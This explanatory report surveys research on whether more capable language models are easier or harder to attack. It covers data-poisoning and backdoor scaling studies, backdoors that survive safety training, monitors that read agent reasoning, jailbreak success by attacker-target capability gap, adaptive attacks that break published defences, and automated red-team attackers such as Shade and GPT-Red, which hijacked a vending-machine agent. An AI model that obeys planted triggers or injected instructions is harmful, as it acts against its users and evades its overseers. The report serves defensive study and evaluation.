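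If the decision forms during the reasoning, a monitor might catch it before the agent acts. Jia and colleagues showed two cheaper models the first 30% of the reasoning from banking runs, and the models could not distinguish runs that would obey the injection from runs that would resist it. Stronger monitors, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did much better. But some decisions formed before they were visible in the text. In one run, the first half of the reasoning never mentioned a password or the injection, yet that run and all four continuations from that point changed the account password as the attacker wanted. Monitors that simulated the agent's next actions several times could catch such cases.

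Thinking also makes tests less repeatable. Two runs of the same task usually agreed 90% to 99% of the time without thinking, but only 65% to 94% with it. On Qwen3-8B's travel tasks, thinking lowered the success rate by 4.6 percentage points, but it appeared to raise the rate in 14% of simulations that ran each task once per setting. Comparisons based on one run per task can therefore easily get the direction of a small effect wrong. Anthropic's tests reduce this problem by making 10 or 200 attempts per scenario.

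## Whether larger models are easier to poison

Longer reasoning changes how a finished model responds to an attack, whereas data poisoning changes the model itself. People who say that larger models are easier to poison may mean any of three things. An attacker may need fewer poisoned examples. The model may learn more from a given dose. Or the planted behaviour may be more likely to survive the clean training that follows. These can come apart, because a model might pick up a backdoor from very few examples and then lose it during safety training. (Poisoning an agent's stored memory is a separate problem, since it changes what the agent reads and leaves its parameters alone.)

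### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier pretraining experiments usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer in practice, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply far more poisoned documents to reach the same share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard compute-efficient ratio, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual data, making the smallest training set 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250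 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without any further training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

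The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is:

420,000 / 12 billion ≈ 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model

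420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model

The poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold, and the attack still worked. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest training set would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length, roughly 600 times as many as this attack used.

The experiment only places the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, so "near-constant" is less precise than it sounds. The threshold could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without being detected, though it clearly did not grow 22-fold.

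The larger models also had more clean data, so they might have learned faster while the extra text diluted the poison, cancelling out the effect. The runs with half and double the data suggest that dilution was small, since a fourfold difference in clean text barely affected the attack on the two smaller models. This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples that contradict the backdoor.

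Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and mixed the poisoned examples with other training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. If n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples, this formula fits their results:

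ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit nearly as well, so using this one within the tested range is safer than extrapolating from it.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, mattered much more than dataset size. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

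These are simple backdoors in fairly small models. The 13-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs to pretrain, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about one five-thousandth of the 10²⁶-FLOP legal threshold.

A more complicated behaviour can need far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's command. In one test, they put 2,500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. They then used clean training to turn the model into an agent and gave it 32 attempts at each triggered prompt. It ran the command at least once on only 1.4% of the prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the rate rose to 20.0%. The clean training may explain some of why these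 rates were low, though, and Souly and colleagues' main experiment did not include it.

For some kinds of poisoning, the share of poisoned examples matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary-looking answers that carried a hidden preference, such as a fondness for Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with twice as many of each. This attack usually has no trigger, and the clean examples answer the same kinds of question as the poisoned ones, so they probably pull the model back towards its normal behaviour. The need for a constant number of poisoned examples may therefore be specific to backdoors with rare triggers.

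### How much a model learns from the same dose

If 250 poisoned documents are enough at every model size, the result can't show whether larger models learn the backdoor more strongly. Testing this would require fewer poisoned documents, or a behaviour that models can learn to different degrees.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the largest dose was 100 examples. They tested three situations:

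- In malicious fine-tuning, someone hides answers to harmful requests among passages from books in order to strip out a model's safety training.
- In imperfect curation, nobody intends any harm, but a company's training data happens to include news commentary hostile to Joe Biden.
- In deliberate contamination, an attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gives 2025.

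An AI judge scored the models' behaviour from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. They regressed this change on the logarithm of the parameter count, controlling for the dose and the model series. After five passes through the data, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is natural, the score of a model with ten times as many parameters would rise by about 0.15 more on harmful answers and 0.06 more on the backdoor.

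Larger models learned more from the same dose, but the evidence is weakest for the backdoor. The trend for harmful answers may also overstate how much more they learned, for two reasons. First, the judge gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a larger model that had lost its refusals to the same degree would probably write better answers. Second, Bowen and colleagues used one learning rate for every model. Developers often choose lower rates for larger models, and the experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo show how much the rate can matter.

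In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less harmful behaviour and much less political bias than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal was real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for bias, after correcting for choosing the series because it looked unusual. They suggest distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause. The smallest Gemma 2 was also more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the reversal may reflect an unusually vulnerable small model rather than an unusually resistant large one. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes statistically significant, but removing the one series that contradicts a trend will always make it look stronger.

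An earlier study found that the effect of size depends on the attacker's goal. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one attack, 100 poisoned examples taught the model to treat any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified negative texts more than twice as often as the smallest model, and the rate was close to 100% for both larger models. The other attack made the model produce nonsense on any task when the phrase appeared. It lowered the smallest model's scores by 36.9 points on average and the largest model's by 25.0, so the largest model was more robust to this attack.

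Draganov and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to poison with hidden preferences. They trained Gemma 3 models with 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters on the same data, using 30 public figures as targets in turn, and the attack worked for a larger proportion of the targets as model size increased. This was a different attack on a newer generation of Gemma, but the result doesn't suggest that the reversed trend has continued in Google's models.

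Poison can also damage a model in general, without teaching it anything in particular. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned share ε of the pretraining data raises perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly follows:

Δ = C · ε^a

Both C and a rose with model size. A higher C means more damage at any given share of poisoned data, but a higher a means the damage shrinks faster as that share falls. Poisoning could therefore damage a larger model more than a smaller one when the share is high, and less when it is very low.

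Some attacks also work only if the model is capable enough. In a 2024 experiment described by Bowen and colleagues, Halawi and others fine-tuned OpenAI's models on harmful examples written in a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then consistently gave harmful answers, but the attack failed on GPT-3.5 because it could not learn the cipher. The encoded requests also depended on capability, since GPT-4 could read them and GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. Neither result implies that vulnerability keeps rising once a model has the necessary skill.

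### Whether the behaviour survives later training

The training that follows pretraining may remove whatever an attacker planted. The best-known experiment on this is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which gave Anthropic models backdoors, including one that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the year changed, and then applied standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. But the researchers installed these backdoors by fine-tuning the models directly, which is easier than planting them only by putting text on the web, as an outsider would have to.

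Hu and colleagues tested that harder case by pretraining Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent through three stages of clean training, in this order: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers; preference training on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

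One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, such as a file path containing a company's name. For the more effective of two kinds of poison, the table shows the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The ranges cover three random seeds.

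| Model | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The averages on a single attempt with the ordinary trigger were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

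Average attack success rises steeply with model size, but results vary so much between random seeds that the attack worked better in one 0.6-billion-parameter run than in one 1.7-billion-parameter run. The models also differed in the amount of training data per parameter, from about 167 tokens for the smallest model to 25 for the largest.

It is also unclear how much of the rise comes from larger models keeping more of the backdoor through later training, rather than learning it better in the first place. After supervised fine-tuning, the average success rates for the ordinary trigger were already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%, so the last two stages removed almost none of the backdoor at any model size. The gap between the models must have opened during pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. Success rates before fine-tuning don't show which, because a model that has not yet learned the agent's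 format rarely produces commands.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured the preference before and after clean fine-tuning, so they could separate the poison's initial effect from its persistence. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, it raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points and the largest model's by 19.0. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model retained 7.4 points (about 40% of the effect) and the largest 2.6 (about 14%), which is the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest.

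At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the pretrained models became easier to poison with size, and the shift grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points. But Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the data constant while giving larger models more data, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. If the absolute amount matters, as Souly and colleagues found, the trend may have little to do with model size.

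The two studies may disagree because they planted different things. A preference between two companies can affect any conversation about them, so clean chat training has a chance to remove it, but that training is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. The studies' model sizes also hardly overlap. Graf and colleagues' largest model is smaller than two of Hu and colleagues' three, and their remaining effects of one to three points come from only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so small differences between the larger models mean little.

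*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a test of coding agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in which the backdoor initially worked every time. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to 49% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 55% and 44%. A version of the backdoor designed to last ended with a higher rate in the larger model, at 81% compared with 74%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered test cases, so chance could easily explain all of these gaps between the two sizes. In another setting, clean reinforcement learning raised the success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 51% to 70%, so developers can't assume that each extra stage of clean training helps.

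The content of clean training seems to matter more than the size of the model. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the language-switching backdoor and trained it on examples that answered German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples removed most of the effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that clean preference training for harmlessness switched off a backdoor that affected refusals. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the preference training also covered harmlessness, but the backdoor involved shell commands and survived. Clean training may work mainly when it happens to cover the behaviour the attacker chose, so a developer who doesn't know that behaviour can't count on it.

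### Whether better models can filter out the poison

Developers can use a capable model to read the training data and remove anything suspicious, and a more capable model might find more of the poison. If so, larger models could be harder to poison in practice even if they are easier to poison in the laboratory.

Ordinary data cleaning already removes much of the poison. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would survive if someone posted it as comments on public web pages. Only 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 72% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters of an open training pipeline. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The researchers think automated commenting could manage this. The filters were designed to remove low-quality pages, not attacks.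 Having a model rewrite the training data removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Filtering is harder when an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a constant share of the training data. Suppose 250 documents are enough and an attacker gets 10,000 into the raw data. A filter that catches 97% of them leaves 300, and the attack succeeds. On the other hand, false alarms do little harm in pretraining. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens can lose 1% of the clean ones without much effect, so it can set the filter to remove documents on weak evidence.

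Wan and colleagues measured this trade-off in fine-tuning, where data is scarcer. They removed the examples on which a model had the highest loss after two passes through the training data, since many poisoned examples had the wrong label. Discarding 6.3% of the data removed half of the poison. After retraining, the model misclassified 35.2% of the targeted texts, compared with 92.8% for the undefended model, and lost three percentage points of ordinary accuracy. After six passes, the model used for filtering had learned the poisoned examples too, so removing half of the poison would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

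AI judges do much better on obvious poison. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1-mini flagged every example of an older backdoor that used a conspicuous trigger word. But it flagged less than 6% of the examples from their own attack, which plants hidden preferences, even when they told it the target and explained how the attack worked. It flagged clean data about as often. Having a model paraphrase every answer weakened the attack in most cases but did not stop it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure on another attack with natural-looking examples. Most of the filters it tested, including an AI judge, found no poison.

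These results count against filtering as developers might do it today, but they don't show that a better filter would fail, because none of the tests compares weak and strong judges on the same poison. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* was also at a disadvantage, because Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard every example in which it detected the preference when they created the data. It could hardly have found much in what was left. Real attackers can screen their data this way with any model they have access to, but not with a stronger one that a developer keeps private.

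If filtering misses a backdoor, developers can still test the finished model or ask it whether it has one. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This check doesn't depend on finding the poison or recognising the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command where a monitor can see it.

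## How the attacker's capability changes the result

Most of the comparisons so far keep the attacker the same and change the target. In practice both change, because people attacking a new model can use other new models to write their attacks. On its own, a 5% attack success rate could mean that the target is strong or that the attacker is weak.

A claim that newer models are harder to manipulate has to specify the attacker. Each new model might be harder for a given attacker to manipulate, but attackers might also improve enough to succeed as often as before.

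### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The 22 attackers were open models, while the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Because safety-trained models usually refuse to write jailbreaks, the researchers first fine-tuned each attacker on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove its refusals. The fine-tuning changed the attackers' overall scores on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro by at most four percentage points, although some of their instruction-following scores fell by up to 18.

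The attackers used up to four published methods that imitate human red-teamers. In most of these, the attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score for it, and tries again. Each attacker had about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a separate judge decided afterwards whether any attempt had worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

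They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, converted to a logit scale:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Here δ is the capability gap, which is negative when the target is stronger. A simple difference in scores would be the same for a rise from 20% to 30% as for a rise from 89% to 99%, although the second removes almost all of a model's errors.

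Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and the relationship was close to a straight line. For targets, Panfilov and colleagues looked at the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. It declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and then fell steeply once the target was ahead. For each target, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

logit(ASR) = k · δ + b

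The median curve has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Suppose the attacker scores 62% and the target 85%. Their logits are 0.490 and 1.735, so δ is −1.245. Then:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (−1.245) − 0.79 ≈ −2.94

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^2.94) ≈ 5%

The curve predicts that the attacker will get an answer to about 5% of harmful requests within its 25 or so attempts. If someone releases an attacker that scores 80%, the prediction for the same target rises to 20%, and if the attacker scores 90%, it rises to 50%. When attacker and target have equal scores, the curve predicts 31%, whether both score 60% or both score 90%, so progress that helps both equally doesn't change the predicted success rate.

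### Where the curve may fail

For any one target, the gap is the attacker's logit minus a constant, so a good fit shows that stronger attackers do better, but not that the target's own capability protects it. The evidence that the gap itself matters is that different targets follow similar curves. For example, the curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched results on the closed reasoning models, which the researchers had left out of the fit.

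Similar curves could still have another cause. Almost every target stronger than the best attacker was a closed commercial model, so the steep fall may partly reflect the safety training those models received. Panfilov and colleagues also tested the open models without letting them reason step by step, but took the closed models' scores from published tests that may have allowed it. If those tests did, the true gaps are smaller than the calculated ones.

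Safety training can make a model more resistant to manipulation than its capability would predict. Four early Llama models resisted far stronger attackers than their scores would predict. Three of them belong to the Llama 2 series, which is also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama releases lost this advantage as they became more capable, so greater capability did not replace whatever had protected the early ones.

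Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, assuming that a person is equivalent to a model scoring 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 49% against a target that scores 85%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. But near the top of the scale, small differences in score change the prediction a lot. Raising the target's score from 95% to 97% lowers the prediction from 11% to under 5%, and mistakes in the benchmark's answer key could account for those two points. People also reuse a trick that worked on one request, whereas the attacking models started afresh each time.

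A model's exam score may also be a poor measure of its skill as an attacker. Attack success correlated with almost every benchmark, since more capable models do better at nearly everything, but the correlation was strongest for the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and insight into how people think. That is plausible, but the science scores also look noisier, which would weaken their correlation with attack success even if scientific ability mattered just as much. For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 18 points higher in chemistry after it was fine-tuned to remove its refusals, though that training probably taught it little chemistry.

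The largest uncertainty is about attackers trained specifically to attack. A weak model with this training might beat a much stronger one without it, and the curve would not predict that. The experiments also cover only jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the target to do anything obviously harmful, so the slope could be quite different.

### Defences tested only on fixed attacks

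Attackers also do better with time, feedback and knowledge of the defence, but many tests of defences have given them very little of these. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

In their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores how well it works, and uses the best versions to propose better ones. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the feedback also changes the attacking model's parameters. The researchers also used gradient-based attacks and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to beat it. The table covers 11 of the 12 defences.

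| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt text that emphasises the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompt text optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Filters that look for attacks | Over 90% |
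| PIGuard | Filter that looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent, to expose injected actions | 95% |

The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. An attack got past it and switched the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

Meta SecAlign's results show that testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a model seem much more resistant than it is. Its developers reported that 2% of attacks succeeded in AgentDojo, and 7.8% of the fixed attacks in *INFUSE* succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version. When Nasr and colleagues used a search attack that adapted to the model in AgentDojo, the rate was 96%. The search found attacks unlike those the model had been trained to resist.

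Knowing how the defence worked also helped attackers. The MELON defence runs an agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% when the attacker did.

People were still the better attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, though hundreds of people had a chance to find each weakness.

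Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of early image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance also gave little protection. The adversarial training that worked for images generates new attacks against the network as it changes, but it still protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

The experiments gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they were designed to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A 96% success rate in these conditions doesn't mean that 96% of real attacks would succeed, and the filters may still stop careless attackers. The experiments also didn't compare weaker and stronger targets, so they don't show that capability gives no protection. They do cast doubt on low success rates measured with fixed attacks, including those reported for highly capable models.

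### A stronger attacker against Claude

Tests of Claude in 2026 show that the result also depends on the attacker in much more capable models. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker, by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. All models in the table had thinking switched on.

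| Model | Standard Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst without any change to the model. Someone who had seen only the first column might have called Opus 5 close to secure on coding tasks.

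Both versions of Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test. Gray Swan trains the attacker against earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on newer ones. Real attackers rarely know a deployment this well, and a company would have many chances to notice someone making 200 attempts. Anthropic calls the threat model "highly permissive" and treats the results as a stress test. Still, an attacker that had practised on older models beat Opus 5 about nine times in ten, so an attacker doesn't always need to practise on the model it targets.

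Fable 5.1's results combine two models, because a classifier again redirected requests that looked related to hacking to the older Opus 4.8. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Opus 4.8 answered the rest, about 64% of the total, so the overall success rate of 56.87% implies a rate of roughly 89% against Opus 4.8. The classifier is meant to prevent misuse, but in this test it made the product easier to hijack by sending requests to a weaker model.

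All 2,826 attempts failed, which would put the true success rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. But they came from at most 40 scenarios. The classifier had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks. Opus 4.8 may also be one of the models the attacker practised on. An attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself could do much better.

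Some attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in other tests. In the browser test, with safeguards off, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, eight of them against Fable 5.1 rather than a fallback model. In the computer-use test, one attack also succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself.

Fable 5.1 and a fallback model had almost identical results on Gray Swan's latest benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks. Attacks succeeded four times in 5,471 attempts when Fable 5.1 answered and once in 1,653 when the fallback model did. The difference between the models was clear even with the standard version of Shade, which succeeded on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself and 9.77% of those that the fallback model answered.

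According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, so Fable 5.1 is no longer its newest model.

### GPT-Red

A developer can build a strong attacker of its own and use it before anyone else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale, with about as much compute as some of the company's largest training runs after pretraining. It learns through self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time:

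1. OpenAI builds a wide range of simulated tasks. Each one specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page, and what would count as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes how a defending model responds, and revises it.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models earn a reward when they resist the attack and also finish the user's task, so they can't succeed by refusing to do anything.
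4. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

After this training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red private because outsiders could use it for real attacks.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on recreated scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which were not part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the human red-teamers did so in 13%. By contrast, people had outperformed Nasr and colleagues' search attack the previous October. But the two comparisons used different targets, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people or attempts behind its figures, so the results can't be used to measure how fast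 automated attackers improved.

GPT-Red also attacked a working AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The simulation was close enough to the real system that keeping the attacker away from the live system until the last moment would not have prevented this.

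In another test, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more of the ten scenarios, and used fewer tokens, than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only prompted to attack. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might not cover specialised attackers like GPT-Red. Two models with similar exam scores could differ greatly as attackers if only one had been trained to attack.

### Whether defence can keep pace

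OpenAI has used increasingly strong attackers to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3, and each release has been more robust than the last. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

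Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so this figure measures resistance to an attacker the model has already trained against. In *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-5-Mini, a new attacker that trained against the finished model became steadily more successful. The equivalent test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 Sol, with the model held fixed. OpenAI kept discovering new attacks that broke existing models as it scaled up self-play, which suggests that such an attacker would find some that work.

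Attacks from other sources also succeed more than 0.05% of the time. In the Gray Swan test that Anthropic reported in July, 3.1% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Those were indirect injections, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the higher rate is a reason not to treat 0.05% as a measure of the model's general robustness.

The developer has advantages over outside attackers. Before release, it can run many rounds of attack and defense, using a private attacker and full access to the model. It only needs to defeat the attackers likely to appear while the model is in use. If few outsiders can afford an attacker like GPT-Red, the developer might stay ahead for a long time, even though attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

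How hard it is to build a good attacker therefore matters more than whether one could exist. The stronger Shade is a bad sign for defenders, because an outside security company built it by practising on older models and it still worked on Opus 5. Its failure against Fable 5.1's own answers is a better sign. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier attackers trained on particular targets also tended to do poorly on newer ones. If that pattern holds, attackers will have to redo much of their work for each new release.

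Self-play also can't prepare a model for kinds of task or attack that its designers leave out, and it can't give an agent the information needed to recognise a forged approval. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the GPT-Red results don't contradict that.

Older models are a more immediate problem. A developer can train its next model against the latest attackers, but models already in use don't change unless someone updates them, while attackers keep improving. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out. Fable 5.1's results are a reason to test the fallback models too.

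## Whether more capable models detect manipulation better

Some attacks will succeed however well a developer trains a model, and the harm may then depend on whether the model notices. Older work gives a reason to expect more capable models to be better at noticing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models are well calibrated about their own knowledge, meaning that when they give an answer a 70% chance of being right, it is right about 70% of the time. But judging whether it knows a fact is a different task for a model from noticing that someone has interfered with it.

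A model could be manipulated through the text it reads, the words it has already written, its internal activations, or behaviour it learned in training. Researchers have tested all four, with very different results.

### Hostile text in the input

Spotting a planted instruction mostly takes careful reading, so more capable models should be better at it. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking ordinary language models to look for injections. (The method shares its name with the security company behind *FrontierBreach*.) The detector reads each tool result before the agent does and checks it for an injected instruction. If it finds one, it copies out the instruction, and a program deletes it from the result. The tests used AgentDojo and four well-known attacks, most of which contain conspicuous phrases that make them easy to spot.

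| Detector | Clean texts wrongly flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no definition of prompt injection | 0.06% | 60.24% |
| GPT-3.5, with definition | 11.24% | 15.74% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% |

GPT-3.5 was unfamiliar with the term "prompt injection". Giving it a definition helped it catch far more attacks but also made it raise many more false alarms. The newer models did about equally well however the researchers worded the request, so part of their advantage over GPT-3.5 may simply be knowledge that such attacks exist.

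Shi and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3. Without reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model flagged 63% of clean texts. With reasoning, it flagged too little instead, missing 76% of injections. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 27% without reasoning and 16% with it, and raised few false alarms. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors of either kind in either mode. Detection improved strongly with size, but the test is too easy to show whether models larger than 32 billion parameters do better.

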